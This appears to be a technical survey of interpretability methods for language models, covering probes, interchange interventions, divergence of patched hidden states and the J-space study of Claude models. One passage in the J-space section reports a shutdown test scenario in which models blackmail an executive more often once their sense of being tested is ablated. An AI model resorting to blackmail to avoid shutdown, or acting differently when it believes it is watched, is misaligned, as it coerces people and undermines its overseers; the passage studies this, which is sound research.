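If the coordinates reveal the model's answer perfectly, a truth probe can match the model's accuracy by reading off that answer. A truth probe at chance therefore implies that the model's answers were no more accurate than chance on those samples, either because it can't do the task unaided or because the samples contained as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first case, the model may have had no information about truth for the probe to find, whereas the second would mean that the subspace omits information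 the model has. The perfect score for predicting the model's answers is also stronger evidence if the model gave both answers often, since a model that nearly always accepts an equation is easy to predict.

The correct answer may be encoded elsewhere in the hidden state. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used probes on hidden states to recover both the model's answer and the correct one, whether or not the two matched, and to predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model was right. Those probes used the whole hidden state and were tested on different problems, so the comparison is loose. A probe might also compute the sum from the numbers in the problem instead of reading a stored result.

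This subspace does well on the first part of the faithfulness criterion, since its value agrees with the model's output even when the output is wrong. The study refutes the label "truth". It also limits the claim about use to one way of asking, because when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers improved through computation that bypassed the subspace.

### Harding's conditions for representation

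The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its inputs, which give a way to judge whether the original label is right. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She calls these conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

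| Condition | Test | "Truth" in the arithmetic subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe recovers the property from new states | Fails |
| Use | Removing the information, and nothing else, makes the output worse in the expected way | Nothing to remove |
| Misrepresentation | Moving the value to the true label improves a wrong output | Seems to pass |

Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the unknown way later layers decode the property. An edit counts as a removal only if it makes every plausible, successful probe less certain, while leaving probes for other properties roughly as they were. To show that the model uses the property, the removal must also change the output "in the expected way". If a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "the man with the children", removing number should bring "is" and "are" to about 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change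 in output doesn't involve number.

The third condition is included because representations should explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines BERT judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, one would change only the part of speech in the hidden state to "noun" and see whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

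The arithmetic swaps resemble this test, but turning wrong answers into right ones is evidence about truth only once the subspace has passed the information test. Without that result, they don't show that the model had misrepresented the truth and that the swap corrected the error. Harding distinguishes misrepresenting something from not representing it at all, and a subspace that carries no information about truth can't misrepresent it.

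It seems more natural to call the subspace a step in producing the model's answer than a representation of that answer in Harding's sense. The answer isn't a property that the input has independently of the model, and a value that always agrees with the output cannot misrepresent it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this account's requirement of misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success on a particular task. It also argues that tying representation to a task makes explanations less general. That is a real drawback for a general theory of what models represent. For claims about use, though, the arithmetic study suggests that Harding is right to specify the task, since the same models relied on the subspace under one prompt and bypassed it under another.

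### Why observation needs an intervention

A subspace whose values track the right variable exactly may still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. For example, Jiang's state $(y, y)$ stores one value twice. A network that computes its output from the first coordinate has the same hidden states and outputs on every ordinary input as a network that uses the second, including when they make mistakes. Recording ordinary forward passes therefore can't show which coordinate either network uses, but inspecting the output weights or swapping a different value into one coordinate can.

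This problem can arise in real models even without exact copies. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that the part of the state inside a concept's subspace and the part outside it have a common cause, the preceding text. Their values are therefore correlated, and one can often predict the concept from the part outside the subspace.

Lasri and colleagues' answer is usage-based probing, which combines observation with an ablation:

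1. Choose a task that a model can't solve without the property, and check that the model solves it.
2. Check that a probe can extract the property from the hidden states. If it can't, there is no point in continuing.
3. Remove the encoding that the probe found, and measure whether the model gets worse at the task.
4. If it does, follow that encoding through the layers.

In BERT, the second step gave very little information about where or how the model uses grammatical number. Probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of nouns and verbs at every layer. Ablations showed that BERT relies on separate subspaces for the two, but the probes did equally well when Lasri and colleagues trained them on nouns and verbs together, which might suggest a single encoding.

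The first step is hard to satisfy because the subject is also the nearest noun in much ordinary text, so a model could choose most verbs correctly from the nearest noun's number alone. An ablation that damaged agreement would then show that the model uses the encoding, but not whether the encoding represents the subject's number or the nearest noun's.

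## Whether patched hidden states resemble natural ones

An interchange intervention combines parts of two natural hidden states, but the model may never produce those parts together. The second half of the faithfulness criterion requires that the model be able to produce the combined state. Grant and colleagues have examined how often patched states fail this requirement and when the failure matters.

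### Why swapping natural values can give an unnatural state

Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. The source state is $c + u$ and the base state is $c + v$, where neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base, so the patched state lies at a squared distance of

$$u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

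from the centre. Each term can be as large as $r^2$, and since the two come from different states, a large value of one doesn't limit the other. If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both states are on the edge of the disc and the patched state is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, 41% too far.

This is the worst case. If we draw the source and the base uniformly from the disc, about 9.5% of swaps land outside it. The proof therefore guarantees that some swaps diverge if we try enough of them, but not that a typical swap does.

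Grant and colleagues also identify the regions that patching cannot leave. A region is patch-closed if swapping any set of coordinates between any two of its states gives another state in the region. They prove that a region is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. If it contains every combination, a swap can't leave it. Conversely, we can build any combination by starting from a state in the region that has the first value, swapping in the second value from a state in the region that has it, and so on. If the region is patch-closed, every swap stays inside it, so it contains the final combination. The only convex patch-closed regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

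DAS rotates the axes and then swaps one fixed subspace. By the same reasoning, its swaps always produce natural states if and only if every natural value inside the subspace occurs with every natural value outside it. If the natural states fill a tilted box, a rotation can line up the axes with the box's sides and meet this condition. No rotation can do so for a disc, because rotating a disc leaves its shape unchanged. For subject number, the rest of the state usually differs between singular and plural subjects too, so some combinations may never occur naturally.

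### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three kinds of edit.

| Edit | Model and site | Edited states | Natural states they should resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching: add the difference between two class averages | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, every layer | 100 contexts, four token positions each | States that have the intended property without an edit |
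| Sparse autoencoder: replace the state with its reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | The original states |
| Boundless DAS: swap a learned subspace | Alpaca, price-bracket task | 1,000 | States with the variable values that the swap should produce |

Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance. For two samples of $N$ states each, it comes to pairing every natural state $h_i$ with a different edited state $\hat h_{\pi(i)}$ so that the average distance is as small as possible:

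$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)} \big\rVert$$

They used a fast approximation to this minimum. All three methods exceeded the baseline distance between natural samples.

Grant and colleagues computed several other measures, including the distance from the edited state to the nearest natural state. Another, the local PCA distance, fits a flat surface to a natural state and its neighbours, keeping 95% of their variance, and measures how far the edited state lies from that surface. None of these measures reflects what the later layers do with the displacement, and the researchers say that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method.

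### Divergence that later computation ignores

The simplest harmless case is a displacement in the null space of the next weight matrix, which doesn't change what the next layer receives. Grant and colleagues extend this to any function $\psi$, which could be all the remaining layers together. The behavioural null space of $\psi$ on a set of states $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}$$

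Their worked example has two variables, $a$ and $b$, that rise and fall together. The output depends on $b$ only through its sign, and they call a subspace with this property behaviourally binary. Suppose $b$ is 1 when $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high. Swapping the low value of $b$ into a state where $a$ is high creates a pair that no input produces, but $b$ is still positive, so the output doesn't change. This result is correct for someone who wants to find out which directions affect the output and how.

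Researchers might even move a hidden state outside the natural distribution on purpose. The obvious way to check that a direction has no effect on the model's output is to move the state along it and see whether the output changes.

### Divergence that opens a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural states in the given context. Their example is a network that takes a hidden state with four entries and computes three units:

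$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

If the units sum to more than 0, the input belongs to class A. Each class has two kinds of natural state. The class A average minus the class B average is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this vector to a class B state should turn it into a class A state.

| State | $h$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Sum |
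|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0.25, 0, 0)$ | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| B, second kind | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | $(0.25, 0, 0)$ | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds both times. With the first kind of B state, the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which is 0 on every natural input, so the success is no evidence of how the network recognises class A.

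The second kind is harder to detect than Grant and colleagues suggest. Here $u_3$ stays at 0 and $u_1$ is active, as in natural A states of the first kind. But $u_1$ is positive only because $h_4$ is 0.5, and $h_4$ is always 0 in natural A states. They recommend checking which units an edit switches on, which would catch the first case but miss the second.

They also recommend projecting the edited state onto the nearest mixture of natural A states. In both cases this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are 0 and the effect is gone. They take its disappearance as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ is the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify that as A either. A mixture of natural states need not be natural, so the disappearance of an effect after projection is weaker evidence that divergence caused it than it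 seems.

A patch can also have a misleading effect through pathways that are active on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example in their appendix where the output is $y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$. On every natural input, $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and the sign of $y$ depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The base is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with $y = 1$, and the source is $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, with $y = -1$. Patching only $h_2$ from the source into the base gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, with $y = -1$. The output takes the source's sign even though $h_3$ and $h_4$ have not changed. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

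### Behaviour changes that the test set misses

An edit can also look harmless because the experimenter tried it in too few contexts. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the network to three classes and add a number $c$ that comes from the context. The scores are now

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1$$

and the highest score wins, with A winning ties against B. After the edit to the first kind of B state, $u_3$ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $c - 0.5$. The answer is A, as intended, until $c$ exceeds 0.75, when it becomes C. On natural states $u_3$ is 0, and C can't win until $c$ exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give the affected range as 0.75 to 1, but by their own weights it extends to 1.25.) If every test context has a $c$ below 0.75, the edit scores 100% and nobody learns that it has made the network answer C in contexts where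 it otherwise wouldn't.

They call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which is impossible, so they ask researchers to report any divergence outside the null space and to test interventions in varied contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice. Its interventions barely changed the first-token probabilities and preserved 92 to 99% of the tokens that followed, but the paper also reports how far they displaced the hidden state, because unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out a dormant change.

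### The verdict depends on the claim

The edit that activates $u_3$ works by an unusual route, but it still shows that adding this vector makes the network answer A, at least in the contexts tested. It gives no evidence that the network normally distinguishes A from B along this vector.

Whether a null-space displacement is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. With $W = (1, 1)$, adding $v = (3, -3)$ to $h$ leaves $Wh$ unchanged but changes each entry's contribution by 3. That is harmless for a claim about the layer's output but potentially misleading for a claim about what one weight contributes. A displacement that doesn't affect the last layer's output may still alter the layers in between. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can be complete, because the list changes with the claim.

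Liu and Chen offer a usable definition of pernicious divergence for claims about a model's normal computation. A divergence is pernicious if the decision depends on later computation that doesn't occur in natural runs with the same output.

### Can distance identify the harmful cases?

Grant and colleagues propose an approximate test for cases where only null-space displacements count as harmless:

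1. Find the edited state's nearest natural neighbours in the intended class and fit a flat surface to them.
2. Take the part $v$ of the edited state that sticks out of this surface.
3. Add $v$ to a range of natural states and record the largest change in the output.
4. Call the divergence harmless if that change is below a chosen tolerance.

Checking such a test requires cases where the answer is known, which Liu and Chen's planted pathways provide. They set each pathway's threshold just above any value their prompts produced in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. If an intervention stops working when the planted pathways are turned off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

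The paper also introduces its own test, which repeats the patched run while keeping each later MLP neuron's activation within its range on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The table gives the probability that each test ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. The table's ranges cover four models and two tasks, subject-verb agreement and pronoun gender.

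| Test | Pathway pushes single neurons outside their normal range | Every neuron stays in range, only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| The test of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |

Distance at the patched site is nearly useless here, and often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking displacement, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. Their own test does much better in the middle column, but they treat that column as a sanity check because keeping neurons in range nearly switches off the planted pathways. No method was reliable in the last column, which is the harder test.

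In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary methods (whole-state patching, mean differences and DAS) depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is some evidence that these methods rarely succeed through the wrong mechanism, but the measurement detects only some such successes. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations.

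Liu and Chen found one exception in Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred DAS from using either the direction it had originally found or the state's main direction of variation. DAS then succeeded on only 6% of agreement examples, and 49 of those 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen can't confirm that these 49 used the wrong mechanism, because the model has no planted pathways to switch off.

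### Training the swap to land near natural states

Instead of sorting harmful divergence from harmless, one can try to reduce all of it. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced in earlier work. It adds a second goal to DAS training:

1. For each pair of inputs, use the causal model to work out which variable values the patched state should have.
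2. Find natural inputs that have exactly those values. If the only variable is subject number and the source is plural, any sentence with a plural subject will do.
3. Average the hidden states on these inputs. The result, $h_{CL}$, is the counterfactual latent vector.
4. Penalise the patched state for its distance from $h_{CL}$ and for pointing in a different direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

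5. Train on $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{DAS}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They applied this to Boundless DAS on the price-bracket task. Few inputs in the dataset had the exact values required, so they generated a suitable input for each pair. With small values of $\epsilon$, divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same. Similar IIA can therefore occur with different amounts of divergence, and ordinary DAS training does not favor the smaller amount.

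A second version compares the states only inside the learned subspaces, so it doesn't penalize differences in the rest of the state. Grant and colleagues tested it without the usual DAS loss, on synthetic states with two meaningful dimensions, sixteen dimensions of noise and ten classes. On classes left out of training, the Earth Mover's Distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. IIA was above 99% for both.

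The counterfactual latent loss had a clearer benefit under a larger shift. They divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, trained on one group and tested on the other. The counterfactual latent loss gave better accuracy than the behavioural loss. Over 30 training runs, each extra 0.1 of divergence in training was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the other group, and divergence explained 73% of the variation. But these runs used different objectives, so other differences between the objectives could account for part of the relationship.

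Averaging is a weak point of the method. In the four-entry network, the average of the natural A states doesn't function as an A state, so the loss would pull edits towards a target that doesn't work. Grant and colleagues don't present the method as a complete solution, and they warn that a smaller divergence can still open a hidden pathway.

In GPT-2 with planted pathways, Liu and Chen applied a penalty to the later layers instead of the patched site, penalising MLP activations for deviating from those of natural runs with the intended answer. On the pronoun task, with pathways that push neurons out of range, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on the pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that the model normally uses, at least 92% of the remaining successes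 still relied on planted pathways. The penalty helps when training can find the genuine route, but successes remain untrustworthy when that route is unavailable.

### Matching the source's output distribution

Bao and colleagues take a different approach with CDAS. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS keeps the swap of ordinary DAS but replaces the cross-entropy loss. It compares the patched run's probabilities for the next token, $p$, with those of the source run, $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

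$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is 0 when the two distributions are identical, so if the source run gives its answer a probability of 60%, raising that answer's probability in the patched run from 60% to 95% increases the loss. Bao and colleagues argue that maximising the probability makes steering prone to overfitting.

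Tanyel and Ayvaz confirmed in tests that the change limits the size of the effect at the readout. CDAS's median effect there was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect of changing the input, depending on the model, so it avoided most of the excess that cross-entropy produces.

Inside the network, the improvement was much smaller. CDAS, the distribution-matching objective, still had effects at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had none, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. CDAS trains every site to reproduce the effect of the whole input, as does the squared-error objective that targets the total effect. At nearly all these sites, the effect was smaller than the total effect, so a limit at the total effect would hardly ever have applied.

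The distributions that CDAS matches are also over words, so its loss does not penalise an unnatural hidden state if the words get the right probabilities.

### What closeness guarantees

Some edits are far larger than natural changes in the hidden state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering vectors that were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. The vectors worked at those lengths but had little effect when scaled down to a natural length.

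Swaps can't go wrong in this way, because they never move the state further than the length of $\Delta$, the difference between the source and base states. The part of $\Delta$ that a swap applies is perpendicular to the part it leaves out, so the patched state is always within $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt{2}$ of either the base or the source. Every swap meets this bound, so meeting it is no evidence in a swap's favour. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit of ordinary length can still activate a hidden pathway. In the three-unit network, the swap along the illusory direction $v$ moved the state by 2.8, half the natural difference of 5.7, while the swap along unit 3 moved it by 4.

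How close is close enough depends on the units that follow. Suppose a unit reads the state through a vector $r$ and its input on natural states is always at least $m$ below the level where it switches on. A patched state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural one changes that input by at most $\lVert r \rVert \varepsilon$, so the unit is certain to stay off if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

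For $u_3$ in the four-entry network, natural A states sit exactly at the threshold, so $m$ is 0 and no distance is small enough to protect against a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's planted pathways also had small margins, which helps explain why measuring distance did not reveal them. Closeness protects against a hidden pathway only if someone knows the margin, and with thousands of neurons in every later layer, the smallest margin is likely to be tiny.

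A natural state at one site doesn't make the whole run natural. In Pythia-410m, on a sentiment task, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the whole state at the adjective and the verb, so every position held a natural state but the combination came from no single input. In two of the later layers, this moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the entire input did.

If the patched state and everything around it exactly match a natural run, the rest of the computation is one the model performs on its own. But, as in the three-unit network, such a patch can't show which part of the state mattered. An experimenter can isolate the concept while keeping the patched state natural only if ordinary inputs already produce every combination of the concept's values with the rest of the state.

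## Subspaces put to several tests at once

Most studies apply only one or two of the five criteria to any one subspace. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an unusually broad set of tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that carry concepts a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. They call the result the J-space and compare it with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many separate processes can read. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

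### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final hidden state at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian contains the derivatives that describe this change. In a single context, it reflects whatever the model happens to be doing there, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

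The rows of $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding, are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the score of "spider", now or later in the text, the most on average. Ranking tokens by the entries of $W_U J_\ell h$ turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

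Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with non-negative weights. They define it this way because there are more tokens than dimensions, so the full set of J-lens vectors can span the whole hidden state. The J-space is therefore not a linear subspace, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of three responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Each intervention still acts on a linear subspace, the span of the vectors it uses.

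To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two J-lens vectors in a matrix $V$, compute the coordinates $c = V^{+}h$ with the pseudoinverse, and exchange them:

$$\hat h = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

If the coordinates are 3 and 0, they become 0 and 3. Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap copies nothing from a second input. The edited state has the coordinate for "ant", but everything outside the two directions still comes from a prompt about spiders, and the model may never produce that combination on its own.

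### Swapping concepts the model does not say

The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answers 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

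The vector for "ant" might contain a small component of the vector for the answer, "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

They then tested whether the J-space carries the effect better than the rest of the state. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting direction into a J-space part, which was a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and typically held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the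 concept's J-space coordinates at their unedited values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers using it to recompute the J-space part.

In a similar experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for swapping the remainder. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the J-lens vectors are the average gradients for saying the words in question. The remainder is what is left after subtracting those vectors, so it is nearly perpendicular to them, and a small step along it will, on average, hardly make those words more likely. The questions about hidden steps are better evidence, because the model has to answer with a different word from the one the experimenter swaps.

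Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap works for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector.

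The change in all the answers about France shows that the edit reaches many components, but not that they read one shared representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, takes the change as evidence of a shared representation, because editing one of several question-specific copies could have altered only one answer. But a single edit can change several copies. Suppose the model writes "France" along four perpendicular directions, always with the same value, and a different component reads each one. If the four uses are equally common, the averaged J-lens vector points along the sum of the four directions, and swapping it replaces all four copies at once. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues make a related distinction in another of the invited responses. They find strong evidence for a set of representations with special uses, but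 are not yet convinced that shared mechanisms unify them.

### Tasks that ignore the swap

For eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that they had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all these tasks.

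In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. Numbers were almost absent from the readout, and swapping the forties for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the readout and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A subspace can therefore be necessary for reporting a quantity but irrelevant to another task that depends on the same quantity.

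### Removing the J-space

In the ablations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the hidden state's projection onto the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a band of layers. They excluded the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply delete the model's answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected, while performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5.

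Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space but routine processing doesn't. Some of this pattern could have a simpler cause. J-lens vectors represent words the model may say at any later point, but the ablation spares only words it may say next. Removing words planned for later would harm a translation or a sonnet more than a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter. This may also be why the ablation harmed performance on TriviaQA, where the model produces a fact, but not on MMLU, where it only chooses one. It doesn't explain the failures on questions with a hidden step, since those answers are short.

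One ablation targeted the model's belief that it was being tested. In the test scenario, the model discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In the third response, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the GPT-2 study by Makelov and colleagues, objects that the edit may only stop the model from writing these words, and that the model may then behave differently because it reads its own text. He still expects a real effect, since the unedited model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

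### Readers, writers and share of the state

To test whether later components read the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues applied the next layer's MLP to single unit vectors. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The writing vectors of neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs no larger than random directions did. Anthropic reports that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space directions as to ordinary ones.

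The method for finding the vectors makes strong reading likely, because they are rows of $W_U J_\ell$ and $J_\ell$ gives most weight to directions that later layers amplify. Butlin and colleagues also warn that we should expect the J-lens to find influential directions, even if each works through a different mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an MLP may respond differently to an isolated direction than to the same direction within a natural state.

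The results for attention heads are harder to attribute to the search. Gurnee and colleagues used the matrices $W_{OV}$ to find heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy each one without turning it into another. The top 1% of heads did both much better for J-lens vectors than the corresponding heads did for randomly rotated copies of the same vectors. Removing these heads while the model read ordinary text left 67% of the 25 top-ranked words in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the controls. So some identifiable heads write J-space content in ordinary forward passes.

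This content is a small part of the state. At a typical position, about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random vectors explain. This small part can still have a large effect, because later weights can amplify a weak signal.

### A partial replication

Nanda and two students repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using an average over only 25 short prompts. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and experiments on multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda says the cause may be experimenter error or a weaker model.

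The most important difference was on questions with a hidden step, where swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. He is still persuaded that models store intermediate results in directions that the J-lens can approximate. The strongest evidence from Claude, that an unspoken concept affects the answer before the model has computed that answer, has not yet been clearly replicated in an open model.

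### A direction for the output language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used a very different search. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, he computed the 150 directions along which hidden states varied most over sentences in two languages, then kept the direction $d$ that best separated the languages. This guarantees that the state varies along $d$ and that its value there is informative about the language, but not that later components use it.

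To steer the output language, he added $\alpha \Delta d$ to the hidden state, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two languages along $d$. At layer 18 of Qwen, with $\alpha = 5$, 99.4% of the characters in the responses to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random directions left it at 86.6%. The controls show that not every edit of this size changes the language. But the edit is five times the natural difference, so although it shows that the direction can be used to change the language, it doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

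Ablation gave weaker results. Replacing the coordinate with its average in Qwen's early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 89.0%, although steering towards English worked in the middle layers. The share fell sharply only at the last layer, to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the encoding of language is partly redundant. Punglia and colleagues removed ten dimensions and found that new probes could still identify the language, which supports this conclusion.

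The size of the edit may explain much of the disagreement, though. The average covers equal numbers of sentences in both languages, so it lies halfway between the two languages' own averages. If the responses have coordinates like those of the calibration sentences, moving a Chinese state to this midpoint is, on average, the same as steering it towards English with $\alpha = 0.5$. Most of the successful steering used $\alpha$ of 2 or more. At the last layer, where ablation worked, $\alpha = 0.5$ was also enough to turn English responses into Chinese ones. Steering every layer with $\alpha = 0.5$ would show whether redundancy is needed to explain the ablation results.

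### A subspace for inferring concepts from examples

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models example pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description to match with a word, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". Llama-3.1 70B was right 75% of the time with one example and 88% with 24.

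They looked for a subspace that represents the concepts in the same way across the middle and late layers. With $X_\ell$ the hidden states at layer $\ell$, one row per concept, they chose a shared representation $G$ and a projection $W_\ell$ for each layer to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell \rVert_F^2, \qquad G^\top G = I$$

This objective doesn't use the model's answers, so an effect on the answers would be a real finding. The relations between concepts inside the subspace also became more similar across different sets of examples as the number of examples grew.

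With $P_\ell = W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ and orthonormal $W_\ell$, they ran four kinds of intervention at the last token and compared them with random subspaces of the same dimension:

- *Patching*: corrupt the examples or the query, restore only the subspace's original value, and measure how much of the right word's lost log probability returns.
- *Ablation*: keep only $(I - P_\ell)h$.
- *Isolation*: keep only $P_\ell h$.
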